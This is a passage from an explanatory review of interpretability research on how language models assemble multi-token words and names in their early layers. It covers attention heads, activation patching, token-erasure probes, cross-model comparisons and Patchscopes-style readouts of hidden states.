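Some attention heads appear to specialise in linking the tokens of one word. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested Pythia 2.8B on 16-token sequences, half of which ended in a four-token word. In one early head, the last token of the word attended most strongly to the word's first token. This pattern did not appear when the last four tokens did not form a word. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) also found heads in the lower layers that carry information from earlier to later parts of a word. These heads were among the most important in their layers for those later parts, but unimportant for other tokens.

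Kamoda and colleagues examined how a head could find the right token using only the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. In the first layer, the state at each position is still just a token vector e plus a position vector p. The score that decides how much position i attends to an earlier position j is therefore

score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

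Here W combines the head's query and key matrices, b comes from the bias of its queries, and σ is the scaling factor that GPT-2 applies to each state before attention. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j), measures how much the pairing of the current token with a particular earlier token adds to the attention score. Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary without giving the model any text.

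The weights of head 7 in the first layer link the parts of names as well as fragments of single words. For the fragment "iens", the head gave its two highest scores, out of 50,257 tokens, to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". It also gave high scores to "Tok" for "yo", "Albert" for "Einstein", "North" for "Korea", and "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse" for "Jackson".

Head 1 instead gave its highest scores to earlier copies of the current token, which would be little help in putting a word together. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores picked out pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text, using AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 scored 0.81 and head 1 scored 0.40.

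A matching token is useful only if it is nearby, since an "Albert" from 300 tokens ago is probably not part of the current name. Two of the six terms depend only on position. One rises steadily towards later positions and the other oscillates, but both are high close to the current token. Together they concentrate attention on the nearest tokens, and head 7 also showed this pattern on real text. Another term depends only on the earlier token, and in head 7 it tended to be higher for rarer tokens.

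The analysis explains where the first layer attends, but not what information the heads pass on or whether the model depends on it. The AUROC test also gives high scores to any frequent pair, whether or not the two tokens form a name. Kamoda and colleagues note that attending to nearby tokens is useful for fragments but unnecessary for words that are already whole. They did not find what switches it off.

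### Testing attention and the MLP separately

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate attention's contribution from the MLP's. Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

They took 8,933 English words that the model normally receives as single tokens and split them artificially. "Table", for instance, became "ta|ble", where the bar marks the split. The whole word then provides a reference for what the model should arrive at. Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is

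canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

where h_split is the layer-30 hidden state at the last token of the split word, and h_whole is the layer-30 state at the same word as a single token. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth. After "Ad|vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "Advance|d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", even though this split follows the word's grammar. It apparently treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

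#### Pairs with the same last token

Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a token. "Po|or" and "err|or" both end in the token "or", but "po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err|or" has 0.48. Any difference at the position of "or" must come from information that attention has brought from "po" or "err".

In the patching experiment, the model processes "err|or", but the experimenter replaces one activation at "or" with the one from "po|or". If the final state then resembles that of "poor", the replaced activation carried information needed to build that word. The result is a share of the gap:

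gap closed = (similarity after patching − similarity before) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity before)

Across 6,409 such pairs, replacing the output of layer-1 attention raised the similarity to the whole word "poor" from 0.44 to 0.69. The similarity in the successful runs was 0.91, so this closed 53 percent of the gap. No other single component at any layer had as large an effect. Patching layer 0, which also contains attention heads, had no effect. The most effective MLP, at layer 2, closed 28 percent of the gap.

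Patching with the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap, so the effect depended on the right first token. With the patch, the model's top prediction matched the one for the whole source word in 27.6 percent of cases, up from 3.5 percent without it. The match rate for successful splits was 60.4 percent.

Attention in early layers also connects separate words, so Busigin and Pinter ran a similar test on sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for these sequences and 50.8 percent for split words. By this measure, layer-1 attention matters about eight times as much when the two tokens belong to one word.

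#### Pairs with the same first token

In the other set of pairs, both words start with the same token. "Fo|lder" succeeds with a canonicity of 0.94, and "fo|od" fails with 0.51. Attention reads from the same first token in both, and its layer-1 outputs at the second token were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching these attention outputs closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53 percent.

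The two figures of 53 percent come from different sets of pairs, so they are not shares of a single process. Together they suggest that attention brings in information about the first token and the MLP combines it with the second. The evidence for the MLP's role is somewhat weaker, because its output for "fo|lder" reflects "lder" as well as the combination. The patch may therefore help partly by supplying the missing second token, with later layers completing the word.

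#### What attention passes on

Most of the attention effect came from three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 closed 7 percent as a pair. All three together closed 39 percent, more than the 24 percent sum of their separate effects. The effect came almost entirely from the value vectors at the first token. Changing the queries, keys or attention weights made almost no difference.

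The vectors that these heads write do not yet represent the whole word. Their average cosine similarity to the word's own embedding was only 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Still, splits with a higher similarity tended to have higher canonicity (a rank correlation of 0.52). Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention shifts the representation slightly towards the right word, and that the MLP does most to form that word's representation.

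#### Turning the MLP up and down

They also multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Removing the output (a factor of 0) lowered canonicity at the second token from 0.95 to 0.78. Canonicity rose smoothly as the factor increased from 0 to 1, then declined at higher factors. Scaling the output at the first token had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter argue that a lookup, in which the MLP either finds a stored word or doesn't, would have produced a step in this curve. The experiment doesn't seem able to show that, because it changes the size of the output after the neurons have responded. Even if a neuron switched fully on for one word and fully off for every other, multiplying its output by 0.2, 0.4 and so on would still move the hidden state gradually. A better test would vary the MLP's input and look for a threshold in its response.

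The drop to 0.78 was the largest from removing any single MLP, though removing the one in layer 0 caused a comparable drop. Removing an MLP from layer 4 onwards had almost no effect. Several layers probably contribute to the result, because much of the similarity survives each removal.

By layer 2, a simple linear probe can predict which splits will succeed. Busigin and Pinter built the probe by subtracting the average hidden state of the least successful fifth of splits from that of the most successful fifth, then scored new words by how far their states lay in that direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words, and a separate probe trained on words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. Leaving out the middle three fifths makes the task easier than it would be on all words. The probe trained on isolated words reached 0.91 on words in sentences, which suggests that the process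 does not depend much on the surrounding text.

### Longer words and the relay through middle tokens

Names often have more than two tokens. Busigin and Pinter extended the method to words split into as many as six, using pairs that differ only at the start, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They replaced the whole hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. The third token added about three layers, and each later token added less than one.

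Distance within the word also matters. When two three-token words differed only in the middle token, the patch reached 80 percent at layer 3 instead of layer 5. The middle token is next to the last one, so its information has a shorter distance to travel.

The last token can attend directly to the first, but some of the information reaches it through the middle tokens. To measure this, Busigin and Pinter started with a successful split and replaced the hidden states at its middle tokens with those from the failed partner. In the example, the middle tokens "ic" and "ipa" are the same in both words, so their hidden states can differ only because they already contain information about "ant" or "part". If the replacement lowers canonicity at "tion", then "tion" was getting some of this information from the middle tokens.

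Each middle token mattered for only two or three layers, and this window shifted roughly one layer later with each token along the word. We would expect this pattern if each token takes in information from the one before it. In "Space Needle", "Need" could likewise take in information about "Space" and pass it on to "le".

The relay through the middle tokens accounts for only part of the transfer. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered canonicity by at most 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words. In five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each state separately, so the middle tokens can partly substitute for one another. Each experiment replaced the states at only one layer, so it would not detect information that had passed through the middle tokens at earlier layers or that they picked up again at later ones.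 The last token probably also gets a good deal of information directly from the first.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main measurements on twelve models from eight families. In every model, the MLPs had their greatest effect during or just after the layers in which attention read the first token. But the number of layers involved varied greatly with how each model represents position.

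GPT-2 and some other models add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as the 40th in the input. Most of the newer models in the comparison use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the distance between them affects how well they match. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The last three columns give the first layer at which patching the hidden state at the last token closed 80 percent of the gap.

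| Model | Layers in model | Position encoding | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | Rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
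| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Learned | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that models take 1 to 5 layers to combine the tokens with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned positions. For two-token words, all six rotary models had finished combining them by layer 3. Patching the hidden state after layer 1 closed 82.8 percent of the gap in GPT-J but only 2.3 percent in GPT-2 XL.

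Model size, training data and tokenizer do not separate the models that combine a name's tokens early from those that do so later. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, for example, share a tokenizer and a training dataset, but GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, takes until layer 5 to combine the tokens, while GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, does so at layer 1. The two still differ in size, and nobody has trained models that differ only in position encoding to test whether it causes the gap. The proposed explanation is that a rotary model can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which token that is. Busigin and Pinter call this untested. It also has to fit with the finding that the smallest GPT-2, which uses learned positions, already favours nearby tokens in its first layer, though perhaps too broadly to single out the previous one.

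In GPT-2 XL, the causal tracing peak at the last subject token was at layer 15, and the model took until layer 14 to combine words of three tokens, the length of "Space Needle". The peak may therefore partly reflect when the name is complete, in addition to any facts added by then. GPT-J combines words much sooner, and researchers also usually edit it at an earlier layer, layer 6 compared with layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Two models are too few to establish a connection, and models may combine familiar names faster than artificially split words.

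### From split words to real names

Busigin and Pinter did not test real names that span several tokens. Their measure requires a single-token version of each word, and "Space Needle" doesn't have one. They say it is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles words and names that the tokenizer always splits.

Models may process artificially split words somewhat differently from names. The word "poor" rarely if ever appears as "po|or" in training, because the tokenizer normally leaves it whole. "Space Needle" appears many times as the same few tokens, so a model could have learned neurons for that exact sequence, like the ones that respond to "social security". For "po|or", the model has to rely on a more general ability to work out a word from its spelling. Canonicity may also undercount successes, since a model could represent a split word in a different but equally usable way.

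Other evidence suggests that at least the attention step is widespread. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions spelled out as single characters. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five tokens that best matched the hidden state at any position. When they blocked attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models. Accuracy also fell substantially when the blocking began in the early layers, but much less when it began later. As they define it, the block also stops each character from attending to itself, which may itself do some damage.

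Models that recovered more tokens did not always keep more of their accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51 to 55 percent of the tokens at its best layer, but lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy when words were split into characters. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56 to 71 percent and lost 31 to 36 points. A model may therefore process a word correctly without producing a state that resembles its normal token, or may recover the word too late to use it. Yang and colleagues also relied on artificial splits, but *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that word-level representations form in the early to middle layers both for artificially split words and for those that the tokenizer normally splits.

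### Do early layers depend mainly on nearby tokens?

If early layers mostly combine tokens into words and names, their hidden states should depend mainly on the last few tokens. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on ordinary text as part of *Fact Finding*, a series that began with Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) and was mainly about how a model recalls facts about athletes.

They ran a model on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and saved the hidden states. They then cut each passage down to the last five or ten tokens before a given position, ran the model again and compared the two hidden states at that position. Hidden states at different tokens share a large component that would make any two look alike, so they subtracted the average state before calculating the cosine similarity.

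With five tokens of context, the similarity was high in the first layers, fell gradually up to about layer 10 and then changed little until a small rise in the final layer. It was below 1 even in the earliest layers, and ten tokens usually did not bring it close to 1 either. Some information from further back therefore arrives early, and the team calls the result a "soft specialisation" in nearby tokens.

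A state might also look stable only because the current token dominates it. To check this, the researchers cut the text down to the current token alone. Even after the first layer, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, so nearby tokens were already having a considerable effect.

With ten tokens of context, similarity after the first layer was extremely high for tokens made up of letters (including word fragments but not very common words), lower for common words such as "the", and lower still for punctuation. The team suggests that the model has to combine word fragments before it can do much else with them, but can start relating common words to more distant text straight away. For punctuation, part of the difference may come from the method. Models sometimes produce an unusually large hidden state for the first full stop or newline in a text, and cutting the passage can make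 a later one the first.

The test measures how far back the relevant text lies, and does not show that the model has combined any tokens into a word. Its result fits Google DeepMind's observation in the same series that adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" did not substantially change the early states at the end of the name.

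## What probes find missing at the last subject token

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the tokens of a name from the hidden state at its last token. By about layer 10 of 32, the earlier tokens had become much harder to read there, and so had the last token itself, even though it is the model's input at that position. The researchers had expected the opposite, because if the early layers combine "Space" and "Needle" at the last token, the hidden state there should contain both words.

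The drop in probe accuracy at the last subject token is called token erasure. The name suggests that the information is gone, but a probe can fail for other reasons, and the evidence so far does not fully distinguish between these explanations.

### The offset probes

Each probe takes the hidden state at one position after one layer and predicts the token at a fixed offset from that position. For the state at "le" in "The Space Needle is", offset 0 is "le", −1 is "Need", −2 is "Space", −3 is "The" and +1 is "is". Feucht and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each of these five offsets in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

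A probe is a single matrix that turns the 4,096 entries of a hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each probe has about 131 million weights for Llama-2-7b and about 525 million for Llama-3-8b, which has a larger vocabulary.

Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on a sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, with no special emphasis on names. For the main test, they used CounterFact prompts that the model answers correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. Using only correct answers helps because a model that names the right city for the Space Needle has usually recognised the tower. If a probe can't find "Space" at the last token, "le", the reason is unlikely to be that the model failed to put the name together.

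On ordinary Pile text, the +1 probes become more accurate with depth, as the model computes its prediction for the next token. This shows that not all probes fail in later layers.

### Which positions show the drop

Feucht and colleagues ran the same probes on several kinds of token for comparison.

| State that the probe reads | Accuracy for the current and previous tokens |
|---|---|
| Last token of a CounterFact subject with two or three tokens | Falls sharply in early layers |
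| First or middle token of a subject | Falls much less, if at all |
| Subject with only one token | Stays near 100 percent for the previous token |
| Other tokens in CounterFact prompts | No comparable drop |
| Last token of a named entity in Wikipedia | Falls sharply in early layers |
| Last token of a multi-token word in Wikipedia | Falls sharply in early layers |
| Any token in unseen Pile text | Declines gradually with depth |

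The last row shows that some loss is normal. Across 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile, the probes for Llama-2-7b became gradually less accurate at identifying the current and previous tokens in deeper layers. At the ends of names, their accuracy falls earlier and more steeply.

The drop also appears in Wikipedia text, so it does not depend on CounterFact's short, repetitive prompts. For Llama-3-8b, the test covered 36,723 entities, identified with a standard language-processing tool, and 91,935 multi-token words, identified by splitting the text at spaces. Feucht and colleagues left out dates, amounts and other numerical entities because Llama-2-7b gives each digit its own token and may process strings of digits differently. Ordinary words such as "intermittent" showed the same drop as names, so it seems to accompany the combination of tokens in general, not just in the names of people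 and places.

When a subject has only one token, the token before it is not part of the name, and the probes could still read that earlier token almost perfectly. If the model cleared the state at the end of every subject to make room for facts about it, that token should have faded too. But the probes' accuracy may overstate how much information about the earlier token remains, because many CounterFact templates put the subject after "of" or "in", as in "The mother tongue of", and a probe can guess such common words with little information.

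The paper is not quite consistent about first and middle tokens. One passage describes a smaller drop there than at the last token, while the caption of the corresponding figure reports the effect only at last tokens. In the 55 percent of prompts that begin with the subject, the "previous token" for the first subject token is the marker that opens every input. A probe reads this marker easily, so Feucht and colleagues left these cases out.

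### A score for erasure

To look for the same pattern in any text, Feucht and colleagues turned it into a number. Let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe for offset i gives to the correct token when it reads the state at position t. For a sequence of n tokens running from position p to position q, the erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

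The sum covers every position t from p to q and the offsets −1 and −2. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores high when its own tokens become harder to read at its later positions, and lower when the tokens before it also become harder to read.

Take "visited the Space Needle", with "Space" and "Needle" as one token each. The numbers below are invented.

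| State at | Token to be read | Part of the name? | Fall in probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Needle" | "Needle" | Yes | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| "Needle" | "Space" | Yes | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| "Needle" | "the" | No | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| "Space" | "the" | No | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| "Space" | "visited" | No | 0 | 0 |

The score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 0) / 5 = 0.27.

If we score "the Space Needle" instead, the two small falls for "the" change sign, because "the" is now inside the sequence, and the total rises to 1.65. There are now seven terms, and if the two new ones, both for tokens before "the", are zero, the score is 1.65 / 7, or about 0.24, slightly lower than for the name without the article.

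Some of the highest scores reflect the arrival of outside context as well as the loss of a word's own tokens. In a two-token sequence, only two of the formula's five terms concern tokens inside the sequence, and neither can exceed 1, so erasure alone can contribute at most 2/5, or 0.4. Yet "storm", which Llama-2-7b received as two tokens in some Pile texts, has an average score of 0.716. The remainder can only come from the other three terms, so tokens before the word must have become more readable between layers 1 and 9, by a combined 1.58 or more. This is plausible because after layer 1 attention has had little opportunity to bring in tokens from two positions back.

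### The implicit vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues proposed the score because they suspect that a model has an implicit vocabulary in addition to the tokenizer's. It would consist of the token sequences that the model treats as single units of meaning, such as "Neil Young" or "break a leg". If erasure is a by-product of forming these units, a search for erasure should find them.

Feucht and colleagues' segmentation algorithm computes ψ for the possible sequences in a document and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list and accepts each sequence that does not overlap one already accepted. Any token left outside a multi-token sequence stands alone. They applied the algorithm to 500 Wikipedia articles and 500 samples from the Pile, kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once, and averaged each one's ψ over its occurrences.

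The 1,808 sequences recovered from Wikipedia for Llama-2-7b include "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "Czech Republic". Multi-token words made up 30.6 percent of the sequences and named entities 14.3 percent, or 44.9 percent together. Some of the others were almost words or names, such as "enn State". The chance baseline for the 44.9 percent is above zero, since a random stretch of a few tokens will sometimes be a word or a name.

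The algorithm found only 1.6 percent of the multi-token words in the articles and 1.6 percent of the entities. Its score uses two layers, and other choices for the later layer did worse.

| Later layer | Sequences that are words | Sequences that are entities | Words found | Entities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.7% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 30.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 32.8% | 16.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
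| 17 | 33.0% | 18.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 21 | 31.9% | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The probes show a steep average drop for multi-token words, but the score misses more than 98 percent of them, which makes it doubtful that the drop is typical of individual words. Most words may still lose information about their tokens, and the score may be a poor detector because it also penalises any fading of the surrounding text and each sequence competes with overlapping sequences. Or the drop may be strong in some words and weak in many others, which an average would hide.

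The results for Llama-3-8b are even more awkward, since only 5 percent of the 892 sequences from Wikipedia were multi-token words or entities. Its tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and splits fewer words, so one might expect its implicit vocabulary to contain longer expressions, and the list does include "gold medalists", "by per capita income" and "Royal Navy". The sequences from the Pile included "thank you for your understanding" and many fragments of program code.

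Not all of these sequences can be units of meaning. In an article about the Australian swimmer Danae Sweetapple, the best-scoring sequence for Llama-2-7b was "Australian Institute", the start of a longer name. For Llama-3-8b it was "After the Games she commented", including the punctuation on either side. The model has no obvious reason to have learned that phrase as a unit, though it may well have learned stock phrases that way. So in Llama-3-8b, a high score is weak evidence that a sequence is a name or a word, even though names and words show the drop on average.

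### Did the probes transfer badly?

The least interesting explanation would be that a linear probe could still read the earlier tokens at the end of a name, but only if it were trained on names. A probe trained on random tokens from the Pile learns how most hidden states encode the previous token. If the states at the ends of names encode it along different directions, the probe will miss it.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether probes do worse at the last subject token because they saw too few of the tokens that make up names during training. They rejected this explanation for Llama-2-7b for two reasons. First, too little training on name tokens should also have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens of names, but accuracy did not drop significantly there. Second, the test sequences appeared in the probes' training data at similar rates for subjects and for other text, with a median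 of zero for both. A few sequences outside the subjects appeared often, but the effect remained after they were removed.

The two arguments are fairly good evidence against rarity as the explanation for the drop in probe accuracy. The comparison with other tokens of the same names is the better one, although it is weaker if those tokens show a drop too, though a smaller one, as another passage in the paper suggests. The comparison does not rule out a special encoding at the ends of names, because first and middle tokens would not have that encoding. The direct test would be to train new probes only on the last tokens of multi-token names and try them on unseen names. If accuracy stayed high past layer 10, most of the apparent erasure would be a failure of the original probes to transfer to last tokens.

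No one appears to have published that test or a direct replication of the offset probes, but two later studies trained and tested probes on the same kind of text. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) read the current token from every layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Unlike the offset probes, their probe maps a hidden state back into the space of the model's token embeddings and picks the closest match. All tokens share one map, so the probe doesn't have to learn separate weights for each rare token.

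In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to predict the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", from the state at its last token. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network and then partly recovered. In English, linear probes started with accuracies between 0.8 and 1.0, which declined with depth in every model family.

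Word identity can therefore become less readable even when the training and test text match. However, both studies average over all kinds of words, many of them single tokens, and the decline they describe is broader than the one at the ends of names. They make it less likely that poor transfer alone explains the steep early drop, but they don't show how much it contributes.

### Is the information still there in another form?

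Nikolaou and colleagues prove that no two prompts share a last-token state, and conclude that a probe never fails because the information is missing. They also found that states move apart with depth. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end, although part of this growth may be because later states are larger.

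Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from hidden states. On GPT-2 small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. But the algorithm uses the states at all positions. It identifies the first token from the first state, then tries candidates for the second token until one reproduces the second state, and so on. By the time it reaches "le", it has already recovered "Space" and "Need". They leave an efficient method for recovering the text from the final state alone to future work.

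The theorem is little help in determining what a model can use, because two states may differ too slightly, or in too complicated a way, for any later layer to respond to the difference. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, offers a more practical standard, treating the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that a state lacks the information. The evidence for erasure is still weak by that standard, since Feucht and colleagues tried only one kind of probe.

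The natural next step is to use a probe that can read nonlinear encodings. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which studies other kinds of information, defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a small neural network at a given layer minus the accuracy of the linear readout there. If the gap for "Space" at "le" widened around layer 10, the model would have re-encoded "Space" in a form that is harder to read linearly. If both accuracies fell together, re-encoding would be less likely.

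Li and Subramani compared a linear probe with a small neural network for dictionary forms, and the network did only slightly better at most depths. They also trained both probes on random labels, one for each word, to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. After they subtracted this baseline, the network did worse than the linear probe. Their summary describes word identity as becoming "increasingly non-linear" with depth. The network's small gain is weak support for that claim, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because the network had only 64 hidden units to separate a very large number of words. Errors were also concentrated in rare words, which suggests that a shortage of training examples explains part of the decline.

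The partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found is better evidence for re-encoding, because attention cannot fetch the current token again from an earlier position. If the token is readable again near the top of the network, it must have passed through the middle layers at its own position in a form that the probe could not read, unless the model could guess it from the preceding text. Rizwan and colleagues describe a "transient re-encoding regime".

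The argument works only for the current token. Information about a previous token such as "Space" could disappear from the state at "le" and return later, because attention can copy it again from the position of "Space". The recovery is also averaged over ordinary text, so it may not occur at the ends of names.

More powerful readers raise a further difficulty. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. One of its training tasks is to write out the text before a given state, in many cases from that state alone. Such a reader might well produce "Space" from a state at "Needle". It could do so because the state still encodes the word "Space", or because the state identifies a tower in Seattle and the reader knows what the tower is called. In the second case, the model has replaced the record of the tokens with something from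 which a knowledgeable reader can work them out. (Whether the whole name can in fact be recovered from this state is a separate question, with experiments of its own.)

### Has the model overwritten the tokens?

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may overwrite information about the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name. They note on their project page that the drop roughly coincides with a stage called subject enrichment. According to Geva and colleagues, the model adds facts about a subject to the state at its last token during this stage.

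Since layers only add to the state, "overwriting" could mean either that a component cancels the vector for "Space" or that other added content makes the vector harder for a probe to detect. An experimenter could tell these apart by measuring, at each layer, how far each component's output at "le" points along or against the direction for "Space". Only cancellation would produce large negative values at about the layers where accuracy falls.

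The timing is compatible with overwriting. Busigin and Pinter's artificially split words were mostly complete by layers 2 to 6 of Llama-2-7B, depending on their length, while the drop that the probes show in the same model centres on about layer 10. The model therefore seems to finish combining the tokens several layers before they become hard to read, as we would expect if it discarded or converted them after use. This also means the drop cannot be the step that forms the word. However, the comparison is between split words and real names, and between a threshold from one method and a curve from another.

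There is some evidence that models acquire the decline during training. Li and Subramani probed training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Probe accuracy for dictionary forms was highest in the early checkpoints and tended to fall as training continued. That would fit a model learning to use its representations for something more useful than the identity of its input, although the result doesn't show what that is.

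### What a causal test would add

The offset probes measure only what a probe can read from the model's states, which may differ from what the model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for instance, a linear probe on a model's final layer identified the right answer 73.9 percent of the time on trials where the model had chosen the wrong one. Conversely, the state at "le" could still carry information about "Space" that affects the answer but that no linear probe can read.

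One way to find out would be to remove the token from the hidden state and see how the answer changes. Yang and colleagues did something similar with words that they had split into characters. At the positions of those characters, they subtracted from each hidden state its component along the direction of the original word's token, from a chosen layer through the last, and then measured how well the model did its task.

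For names, the experimenter would remove the direction for "Space" at "le", first at layer 2 and then at layer 12. If the model has finished using the information about "Space" by layer 12, removing the direction there should do no harm, but removing it at layer 2 should make it harder for the model to recognise the Space Needle.

After subtracting one direction, the experimenter should train a fresh probe on the altered states, because the same information may be readable along another direction. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), even thorough removal of this kind eliminates only what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear trace may survive. Harm after removal would show only that the model depends on the removed directions, which may also carry other information it uses, including the identity of the tower.

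A complementary test would prevent the drop by adding the vector for "Space" back into the state at "le" after layer 10, with the model otherwise processing "Space Needle" normally. If removing the token information serves a purpose, such as stopping later layers from treating the name as two unrelated words, the model should then recall the city less reliably. If recall didn't change, the drop would look more like a side effect. The added vector would have to match the size it had in earlier layers, since any large addition can disrupt a model.

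No published study appears to have tried either test on real names. Busigin and Pinter come closest by swapping the whole state between words such as "po|or" and "err|or". But this moves the word's identity and any remaining trace of "po" together, so it doesn't show which of them the later layers rely on.

Losing information about a name's tokens at its last position may not harm the model, because attention can still read each token at its own position, and models appear to use separate heads for exact copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that a model paraphrases a passage it would otherwise repeat word for word when enough of those heads are disabled.

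## How much of the name the last subject token still holds

The model can do far more with a hidden state than a linear probe can, because it can pass the state through every layer and generate its answer one token at a time. Several research groups have therefore given a model only the hidden state at the last token of a word or name and tested whether it can generate the whole word or name. For the Space Needle, the model would have to generate "Space Needle" from the state at "le".

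### Letting the model describe a hidden state

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) adapts activation patching to read hidden states. The experimenter runs the model on a source text and saves the state at one position and layer. The experimenter then runs the model on a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about x", replaces the state at "x" with the saved one, and lets the model continue the text. The experimenter can look for other information by changing this prompt, for example to "The capital of x is" to look for a capital city.

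The second run gets information about the source text only through this one state, but the layers that process the state can add knowledge from the model's weights. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can work the answer out from the state, but not that the state contains it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to follow names through the early layers of Vicuna 13B. They gave the model three examples of names with short descriptions, then the state from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described a country when given states from the first three layers, a royal title with layers 4 and 5, and Diana with layer 6. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The last token's state seems to include words from further back in the name as the layers progress.

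They also tested 200 very popular and 200 obscure subjects, and compared the generated descriptions with those in Wikipedia. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the obscure subjects. The fall may come from the method, because when a state is inserted at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder "x", and later positions can still attend to it there.

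A fluent answer can also be wrong about the state. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tests this with objects that have an unusual colour in the source text, like a blue banana. The second prompt asks which of two colours "x" has. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) report in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that the study found familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted state.

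Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared Patchscopes with simply giving Llama-3.1-8B the source text and the question, with no inserted state. The direct approach averaged 64 percent on six kinds of factual question, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. A model that has already learned the facts needs only enough information to identify the subject. The same problem arises with names, because a model that can identify the Space Needle from a state can already spell its name.

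### Whole words from their last fragments

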